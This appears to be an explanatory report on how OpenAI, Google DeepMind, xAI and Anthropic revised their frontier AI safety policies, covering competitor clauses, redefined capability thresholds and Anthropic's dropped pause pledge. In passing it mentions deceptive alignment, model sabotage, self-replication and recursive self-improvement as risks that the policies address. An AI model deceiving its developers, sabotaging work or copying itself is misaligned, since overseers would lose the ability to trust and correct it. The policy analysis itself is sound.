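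Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 2 compares a model's help with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so the High threshold doesn't rise as other companies' chatbots improve. It also covers powerful agents that OpenAI uses only internally. If a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI needs safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before deploying it widely inside the company. The beta's one sentence on this danger applied only at the critical level. Stein-Perlman thought the new coverage was much better, though he and Mowshowitz noted that only cybersecurity clearly triggers it.

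### OpenAI's competitor clause

The beta had no provision for what rivals might do. Under version 2, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model there without comparable protections. It must also meet three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
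- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The change log calls this a clarification of OpenAI's "focus on marginal risk", the risk that a model adds to what already exists. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause more prominently but makes it sound narrower. The announcement refers to a rival releasing a high-risk system, but the clause also applies if a rival has only developed one.

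The clause also covers Critical models. If a rival's conduct lets OpenAI require weaker safeguards for these models, OpenAI can more easily end the halt on developing them.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause pointed to a race to the bottom. Stein-Perlman and Mowshowitz, both sharply critical of the company elsewhere, mostly approved of the clause. Stein-Perlman thought a promise to publicly admit to lowering safeguards was better than the alternative, and that the clause might make such an admission easier. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to have to name the rival and explain what it had done. He also worried that two companies could each claim the other was reckless.

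The third condition should prevent a race to the bottom if companies measure safeguards in the same way, but they have no agreed scale for doing so. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 10 on such a scale and a rival's rated 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 but no lower, and the rival couldn't use a similar clause to drop below 3, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. If each company instead rates its own safeguards above the other's, both can keep lowering them. OpenAI's clause is still stricter than the footnote Anthropic added in October 2024, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than the rival.

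In OpenAI's ordinary decisions, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't cover that judgment. As the policy is written, OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without using the clause, and so without telling anyone.

### What OpenAI left out of its change log

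Within a day of version 2's release, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to the promise to test versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. He added that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that OpenAI had not been strictly required to update it.

Adler had already written about this promise in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to such tests and praised it for doing so, but he found limited evidence that it was carrying them out. Stein-Perlman stated flatly that OpenAI had ignored this part of the beta. If they are right, version 2 brought the policy into line with what the company was already doing. Anthropic disclosed its lapses when it rewrote its policy in 2024, but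 OpenAI did not say in its change log whether it had kept the promise it was narrowing.

A reasonable argument supports the new rule. Fine-tuning a copy of a model to design weapons may make it better at this than the general version. Anyone can do that if OpenAI publishes the model's weights. Most attackers can't when the weights are kept private, so testing such a model without fine-tuning comes closer to the threat they pose. OpenAI also treats letting customers fine-tune a model as a change that may require new tests. The argument fails if someone steals the weights, because the thief could then fine-tune the model.

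OpenAI did carry out tests of this kind for gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it published. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious actor could fine-tune the model to reach High capability, and made 17 recommendations. The review was narrow because OpenAI considered only improvements it could make within 14 business days.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Adler publicly. Goldman and Kahn quoted no reply, and OpenAI did not mention fine-tuned tests in its announcement. A spokesperson responded that day to a related complaint, that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson pointed to the new framework and said the company's practices were rigorous.

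The change log omits at least two other weakened promises. In the 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to test models throughout training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. Version 2 requires tests before release, and during development only if the company's forecasts and threat models justify them. OpenAI explained in general terms that it could now improve models without much additional training. That is a good reason not to rely on compute alone, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI removed the compute trigger altogether, especially as the beta already included another trigger.

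OpenAI had also promised that independent third parties would audit its test results. Under version 2, it uses outside evaluators if they are available and it decides that a release warrants them. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest", because in his view OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise too. Version 2 does add regular outside security audits for High models. The change log records that OpenAI gave less priority to safety drills, which the beta had required at least once a year.

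The procedure for changing the policy also became looser. Under the beta, staff who proposed a change had to submit the new text and a summary of the evidence for and against the change. Version 2 says only that the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes a recommendation, though it adds a review of the whole policy at least once a year. Mowshowitz advised readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete. OpenAI had accurately introduced it as a list of "key changes", but readers can't tell from such a list what the company considered minor.

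OpenAI released its next models, o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April 2025, one day after it published version 2. In their system card, a report on the models' abilities and safety tests, OpenAI described this as the first launch under version 2. The Safety Advisory Group found that neither model reached High in any tracked area, so there is no sign that OpenAI needed the new rules to release them. But version 2 had been public for only one day, while METR's outside tests of earlier versions of the two models had taken 15 days, so outsiders had no chance to question the new rules before OpenAI applied them. OpenAI has since begun another rewrite, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

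### Google DeepMind's three versions

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. A critical post, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, counted seven of them. A model crossed the autonomy threshold if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The company aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and after every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI.

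This version committed Google DeepMind to rather little. If a model set off a warning before the mitigations were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests, so it could follow the policy without pausing. The policy set out a "spectrum of mitigation options".

Google DeepMind (2025) published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025. The new version dropped the autonomy threshold and merged the two biological thresholds into one covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also added thresholds for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing different ones, and proposed automated monitoring to detect it.

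Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is firmer on release than on security. The company makes a model generally available only after an internal governance body has accepted the case that it is safe. The security levels, which matter while a model is still in training, are recommendations to the whole industry, and the company wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This is in effect a competitor clause, but unlike the one OpenAI introduced two months later, it doesn't require the company to announce when it uses the clause or to keep its safeguards stronger than its rivals'.

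Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed on 22 September 2025 and mostly made the policy stricter. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had dropped persuasion five months earlier, partly because it did not think such harm met its definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind also began to require safety reviews before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research, having previously reviewed only external launches. The new version includes a summary of the criteria for accepting a risk. The security levels remained recommendations in this version and the next, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). Google DeepMind issued a press release with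 each of the three versions it published up to the end of 2025.

Anthropic (October 2024), Google DeepMind (February 2025) and OpenAI (April 2025) each downgraded or dropped self-replication as a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons, and each change looks modest on its own. The combined effect, which no single company's changelog would have shown, was that by mid-2025 none of the three had a threshold that required stronger safeguards simply because a model could copy itself and survive without human help.

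### xAI's missed date

xAI published a draft policy on 10 February 2025 and said that it planned to release an updated version within three months. It published one on 20 August, more than three months late. In the meantime, it released a new flagship model, Grok 4, with only the draft in place. Missing a date for a revision can weaken a policy as much as an edit does, since a company can release models while the rules are unfinished, and there is no new text for outsiders to compare with the old.

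### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's changes compared

For OpenAI, "announced" means that the change log identifies the change. For Google DeepMind, it means that the company's public announcement does.

| Date | Clause | Old duty | New duty | Direction | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: release | Risk must score medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risk | Unclear | Yes |
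| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: further development | Mitigations needed if a model reaches critical or OpenAI expects it to | Halt if a model reaches Critical, until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Mixed | In general terms |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: persuasion | Release and development limits | None in the framework | Weaker | Yes |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: self-replication | No further development at critical without mitigations | Research only, no threshold | Weaker | Yes |
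| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: self-improvement | Critical if a model does AI research fully autonomously | Critical if superhuman, or if progress is five times faster for months | Weaker | No |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: wide internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity | None specific to misaligned models | Safeguards against the model itself | Stronger | In general terms |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: competitor clause | None | May lower safeguards on three conditions | Weaker | As a clarification |
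| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: fine-tuned tests | Test versions tuned for each kind of misuse | Match attackers' expected access, such as fine-tuning if weights are public | Weaker | No |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: tests during training | Include every doubling of effective compute | Only if forecasts and threat models justify them | Weaker | No |
| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: audits of test results | Independent third parties audit | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks it warranted | Weaker | No |
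| 15 Apr 2025 | OpenAI: safety drills | At least once a year | None | Weaker | Yes |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind: autonomy | Threshold for self-replication | None | Weaker | Unclear |
| 4 Feb 2025 | Google DeepMind: deceptive alignment | None | New thresholds, with monitoring | Stronger | Yes |
| 22 Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | None | New threshold | Stronger | Yes |
| 22 Sep 2025 | Google DeepMind: models that speed up AI research | Safety review before external launch | Also before large-scale internal use | Stronger | Yes |

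## How can a threshold be redefined while the commitment stays in place?

A developer can change how a capability threshold works without changing the sentence that defines it or the promise to act when a model reaches it. It can change the test staff use to tell whether a model has reached the threshold, its interpretation of vague words in the definition, or the details of the required response, which may be in another document.

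The most direct way to redefine a threshold is to edit its definition, as OpenAI did with its Critical threshold in 2025. Anthropic has also edited its threshold for automated AI research, wording it three different ways between February and July 2026. Anthropic's few remaining commitments to delay a model all depend on that definition.

### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic wants this threshold to mark the point where AI speeds up AI research so much that every other danger could arrive quickly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the measure from 2024, which used a fixed past period as the baseline. A model reached the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

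Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, set out two ways to reach the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is met if progress runs at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and it is plausible that automation explains much of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still more acceleration.

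Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps both routes but adds a second comparison to the doubling. Progress must also be at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, sustained over at least three generations of models.

In the policy's example of doubling, computing power grows 3× in a year and efficiency improves 3×, so effective compute grows 9×. A company moving at double that rate would fit two years of growth into one, for an increase of about 81× (9 × 9).

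Doubling the rate of progress in this sense requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows 3× a year, efficiency has to improve 27× to reach 81×, which is three years of efficiency gains in one. Those gains depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that the two inputs matter about equally, in which case the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in efficiency gains. To triple the speed of efficiency gains, AI would have to make researchers about nine times as productive. If it only doubled their productivity, efficiency would improve about 1.4 times as fast, and effective compute would grow about 14× a year.

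Anthropic gave this difference as its reason for the April edit. Readers had pointed out that the wording in version 3.0 could refer to either kind of doubling, and Anthropic wrote on its website that it had always meant progress in overall capabilities. It also wrote there that the edit did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the policy's changelog it wrote that the edit involved "some substantive changes". Anthropic did not mention in either place that it had replaced a historical baseline with a hypothetical one, although the website links to a redline.

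### A slowdown that AI makes up for

A hypothetical case shows why the baseline matters. Suppose progress ran at 9× a year from 2018 to 2024, also the fastest rate Anthropic has seen without help from AI. Then the easy discoveries run out, and the rate would fall to 3× without AI. AI systems make up the whole loss, so progress stays at 9×.

Under version 3.1, this case crosses the threshold. Two years of progress at the expected 3× a year would give 9×, and automation is letting Anthropic get that in one year. The text required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, which is easy to satisfy even if Anthropic objects that a steady rate isn't accelerating.

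Under version 3.4, the case does not cross. Progress would also have to be double the earlier 9×, and 9× is nowhere near 81×.

Version 3.0 is harder to apply. Two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate come to 81×, so under the meaning Anthropic says it intended, a company progressing at 9× a year is only matching that rate and doesn't cross the threshold. If the threshold refers to researchers' productivity, the company does cross it, because AI can't double overall progress without at least doubling what researchers get done. The company therefore most likely didn't meet the threshold in February, met it in April, and didn't meet it in July. For this case, the July edit removed a result that Anthropic had introduced, perhaps by accident, three months earlier.

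Anthropic addressed almost exactly this case in the July changelog. It had decided that the threshold would not count as crossed if progress were steady or slowing but much faster than it would be without AI, because other factors might keep cancelling out the acceleration from AI. It added that the threshold was meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and that this had proven difficult to define.

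That reason is coherent, but it holds only if the slowdown lasts. If a temporary chip shortage had caused it, the rate without AI could return to 9× when the shortage ended. AI that still doubled the rate would then push it to 81×, and no earlier trigger would have prompted Anthropic to prepare for that.

The July edit also excludes more cases than the reason for it covers. Suppose progress without AI would again be 3×, but AI raises it to 27×. Progress would then be one and a half times as fast as it has ever been, and most of it would come from AI. This crosses the threshold under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4, even though the rate is neither steady nor slowing. Between the two versions, Anthropic also changed the last condition to require that further acceleration seem likely, rather than just possible. The July changelog doesn't list that change separately.

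Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a section on the updated threshold and covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the edit took effect. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed acceleration by a factor of less than two. METR, which had access to a private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Because 1.97 is so close to two, the choice of baseline could determine whether the models counted as having crossed the threshold.

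### What else the definition controls

In Anthropic's policy, a model is "highly capable" if the company concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. Several other rules use that term, so editing the threshold also changes those rules.

One of these rules requires Anthropic to obtain an external review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Anthropic counts redactions as significant if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The reviewer receives a nearly complete text and may publish criticism of it.

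The other rules contain what remains of Anthropic's duty to pause. If Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. Anthropic also commits to try to match a rival's better safeguard where the cost is comparable, but this commitment does not use the term or necessarily require any delay.

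Changing how Anthropic measures research progress can therefore postpone both a compulsory review and a possible pause. Anthropic did not mention these effects when it explained the July edit. It did exceed the minimum requirement for review by giving METR access before concluding that it had met the threshold. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, whether or not a model is highly capable. The duties to delay have no similar backup, though the policy leaves Anthropic free to pause voluntarily.

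The April edit also made the terms fit together less well. "Highly capable" describes a model, and in version 3.0 the threshold did too. Since the edit, Anthropic can also meet the threshold through its pace of progress, which may come from many models and from its staff.

This became a practical problem in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended share prospectus quoted by Zinner, it wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements can both be true, but together they leave it unclear whether any existing model is highly capable. The first duty to delay extends to models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", so it could still apply if the company also had a clear lead. Anthropic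 said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Replacing the test or moving the detail

A developer can also keep a definition and change the evidence it accepts, as Anthropic did in 2024 when it replaced the sample tasks for autonomy. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level researcher. By then, models had reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that a model fell short of that level. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

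Asking people who work with the model every day is reasonable when tests are no longer informative. But sixteen people are a small sample, they work for the company that makes the model, and outsiders can't repeat the exercise the way they could repeat a test. A threshold that once depended on measured performance came to depend largely on employees' opinions, without its wording having to change.

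Anthropic wrote on 10 February 2026 that Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". To avoid relying on such assessments alone, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had previously promised such reports for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

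Two weeks later, version 3.0 no longer contained that threshold. The remaining research threshold required a much greater step, a doubling of progress. A new threshold for models with opportunities for high-stakes sabotage served part of the old one's purpose, and Anthropic may well have been right that sabotage was the more urgent concern. But the promise to act on automated research now applied only at a higher threshold, just when Anthropic was finding it difficult to rule out that the lower one had been met.

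A developer can also move the details of a commitment into a document that is easier to change. GovAI noted that, at the research threshold, Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of planned safety work. The board must approve changes to the policy, but Anthropic only has to share the Roadmap with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the policy, the Roadmap can change and its goals are not hard commitments.

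The policy and the Roadmap don't always set the same standard. In the policy, Anthropic plans to make its internal testing better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding them. The corresponding Roadmap goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic could achieve it by matching the outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties for its biological weapons filters. That is progress, but completing the narrower goal doesn't show that Anthropic has fulfilled the plan in the policy.

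Moving detail out makes sense because a research plan needs to change more often than a board meets. Anthropic also limits the damage by promising to try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it, and by keeping the old wording of completed or modified goals in a public archive.

### Who decides what the words mean

A threshold can be redefined without an edit if the person applying the policy can choose between two readings. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and also proposes changes to the policy. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The rules on board approval and the changelog apply to edits, not to new interpretations. Staff can report suspected breaches, and reports about the officer can go to a board member. The yearly outside review covers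 only the main procedures, not the substance of decisions.

Some of the questions the policy leaves open are large, even if a board is poorly placed to settle every small question about how to measure progress. Version 3.4 compares progress with the fastest period before AI made a significant contribution, so someone must decide when AI's contribution became significant. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up of 2025 came from other causes, and that AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster rate. If progress had reached 27× before AI's help became significant, and had stayed there for three generations of models, the bar would rise from 81× to 27 × 27, or 729×. The policy also doesn't settle whether a doubling is "attributable" to automation when something else started it and AI sustains it.

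Outsiders have only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment as finding that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic would have crossed the threshold at some rates in that range but not at others. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had crossed it.

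Discretion can also make a policy stricter. The threshold is met if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling, and in November it relied on an expectation. It could have argued for waiting until it had evidence from its current models.

Google used discretion over a different word, "deployed". In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document in which it normally reports safety results. A Google product head told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Within days, anyone with a free account could use the model. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and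 asking it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments.

The "experimental" label matters because Google DeepMind's policy tied its internal safety approval to "general availability", and an experimental release comes before that. Developers have good reason to try out a model on a limited group before completing every document. That reason is much weaker when anyone can sign up, since a malicious user can do the same things with an experimental model as with a finished one. A later complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex also depended on how to read an unclear phrase.

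### Telling a clarification from a weakening

Developers often describe an edit as a clarification, and sometimes it is one. Readers can test this by listing cases where the old and new wordings might lead to different results, then working out the result under each. An edit that settles a case the old wording left unclear clarifies the policy, but removing a duty that the old wording clearly imposed weakens it, even if the developer has good reasons and always intended the new meaning.

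The table applies this to the research threshold, using invented cases. They all assume that 9× a year was both the average rate for 2018–2024 and the fastest rate without AI. In rows that give only rates, AI accounts for the difference and further acceleration seems likely, except in the first row, where the rate is steady.

| Case | Crosses in 3.0? | Crosses in 3.1? | Crosses in 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
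| 3× without AI, 9× with it | Probably not | Yes | No |
| 3× without AI, 27× with it | Probably not | Yes | No |
| 27× without AI, 81× with it | Arguably | No | No |
| 9× without AI, 81× with it; further acceleration possible but unlikely | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models could replace all researchers at competitive cost, but progress stays at 9× | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The April edit made the threshold easier to reach when progress would otherwise have slowed, and it added the case where models could replace the staff. It also made the threshold harder to reach when progress would have sped up anyway, because the expected rate would then be higher. Calling the edit mostly a clarification understates the change, but it didn't consistently favour the company.

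In the July edit, Anthropic added one condition and tightened another, so some cases that crossed the threshold under version 3.1 no longer cross it under version 3.4, and no new cases do. The edit therefore meets the definition of a weakening change, whatever its merits. It was only partly quiet, because Anthropic announced the main change and explained it with a case of its own. A list like this would have revealed the other differences.

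The same exercise works for a new test or interpretation if the developer writes down the old one. But a developer can choose cases that make an edit look harmless, so outsiders need to be able to add their own. Estimates of acceleration also range from 1.3 to 3, so even a complete list may not be enough to determine which row a company is in.

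## Why did Anthropic drop its unilateral pause commitment, and did its revision procedure work?

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that, regardless of what its rivals did, it would stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It kept only narrower duties to delay, which depend on its automated research threshold. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. Company officials told TIME about the decision, and Billy Perrigo reported there that Anthropic was dropping the "central pledge" of its policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but denied that the change was a U-turn. Mowshowitz quotes both men in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*,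 which gathers reactions to the change.

### What Anthropic promises instead

Until February, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models unless its safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI notes that version 3.0 drops this language. A table in the new policy lists, for each capability threshold, what Anthropic will do on its own and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

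Anthropic now publishes both what it believes would be safe and the lower standard it promises to meet, and the two can be far apart. If a model could help an expert team make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic promises to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise governments on detection and response. For the industry, it recommends a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal the model. It expects this to take roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for stopping theft by states. Under its old policy, Anthropic had expected to need ASL-4 security itself at about this level of capability.

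Anthropic also removed other parts of the policy, which drew less attention. It no longer has to make a written case that it has contained the risks from a model that could replace an entry-level researcher. According to GovAI, Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the policy without explaining why. It did not lower any protection already in place, and its promise to keep the ASL-3 protections is its firmest remaining unilateral commitment.

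The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces the old policy as the way to push staff to build better safeguards, and Anthropic grades its own progress. By 2 April, Anthropic had achieved two of the roadmap's goals by launching a set of "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. The first goal only required launching the projects, which is much easier than completing them, but Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

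Anthropic also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. These reports matter most if a model turns out to be dangerous. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop if a model crossed a threshold without the required safeguards, unless it used the competitor clause. Under version 3.0, staff estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and the company must acknowledge a significant risk even if rivals' models make its own contribution to it small.

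Anthropic may still go ahead if it argues that its models add little to a danger that already exists. It must then describe how rivals compare, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve the report by themselves, but if this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic has replaced its commitment to pause with a duty to publicly justify going ahead and get two more approvals.

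### When Anthropic would still have to delay

Both remaining duties to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the research threshold. One applies only if there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's duty to delay lasts only while it has a significant lead, and delaying shrinks that lead. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead, a lead stops being significant at two months, and the missing safeguards take ten months to build. If rivals keep their pace, the duty ends after six months, with four months of work left. Anthropic could then continue without the safeguards.

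The other duty applies only if there is "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue convincingly that they have contained the risk. It therefore doesn't apply if even one of them is careless.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | Must it delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival is close | Yes, until it can show that it has contained the risk or its lead shrinks |
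| Rivals are close, with strong evidence that all are careful | Yes, until it matches them |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | No |
| Rivals are close and Anthropic can't tell how careful they are | No |

The situation in the last row may be the most common. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it is very hard to learn about competitors' safeguards, or even the models they use only internally. He opposed a duty to pause whenever evidence about rivals was missing, because it might bind the company to something burdensome that nobody thought was a good idea. He considered both the benefits and drawbacks of the delay duties "pretty low" as written, but thought they could prevent a race to the bottom if every developer published strong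 evidence of its own safety.

These conditions have mattered more since November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold, based on the models it expected to build. What Anthropic believes about its competitors now largely determines whether it has to delay.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

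Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of developing AI within two years that would need protection from state-backed thieves. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting releases severely enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic cites RAND's finding that meeting RAND's highest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

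A careless rival does not by itself make a pause harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's work adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe if it goes ahead now and one point if it waits for safeguards, while a reckless rival adds three. If the rival behaves the same way in both cases, pausing removes one point. Pausing makes the world less safe only if it raises the danger from everyone else by more than one point, for example because the rival gains customers and staff or because less safety research gets done. The 2024 competitor clause rested on a more modest claim, that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small and so pausing would achieve little.

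There is little evidence for the stronger claim. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit, but he chose not to name them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, though he thinks the benefits of leading outweigh this drawback. But if Anthropic's progress pushes rivals to go faster, a pause might let some of them slow down.

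GovAI and Karnofsky disagree about how governments would have reacted to a pause. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action. Karnofsky expects that in the present climate it would have made Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist", partly because danger is hard to prove, as Anthropic had already found with biological weapons. Anthropic adds that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. A developer that paused at this stage would therefore have little evidence of danger to present.

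This is a good reason not to promise a pause of several years on the basis of a doubtful test, but a weaker reason not to promise one of several weeks. When Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), its shares rose, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Delaying a release costs less than halting training, and one market reaction proves little. Even so, a commitment to pause for a limited period and then publish a decision on whether to continue would have avoided much of Anthropic's objection.

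GovAI also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, and that it had done less than its own argument called for. Amodei has since partly done this. In November he proposed legislation that would limit how fast AI can improve itself and govern the pace of the leading developers, though he still called pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

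### Whether the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement

Karnofsky's other main argument is that Risk Reports are likely to be more candid if their conclusions have milder consequences. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a damaging pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

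The events of November offer some support for this. Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration of AI research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic did not expect to be able to build quickly. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without automatically having to stop. Zinner reports that Anthropic first wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and then that it had. But Anthropic had other reasons to be frank. It was making disclosures to investors, and five days earlier METR had published its view that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

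Milder consequences also make the declaration less useful. Readers in 2025 could have inferred from it that Anthropic would have to stop or explain why not, but readers in November 2026 learned something about the company's research without being able to tell what the company would do next.

The old policy also had successes. Karnofsky credits it with Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons, which needed help from many teams with other priorities. He concludes that pressure works when a target is difficult but achievable, and thinks staff no longer had the same focus when they turned to ASL-4. As he acknowledges, it is unclear whether embarrassment over a missed Roadmap goal will motivate them as much as the threat of a halt did.

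### What Anthropic could have known in 2023

Anthropic and its advisers knew about the competition problem from the start. METR wrote in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and that cautious developers might slow down while others rushed ahead. Anthropic now says it recognised even then that it probably couldn't build some of the later safeguards alone. It hoped governments would see the danger by the time it needed them.

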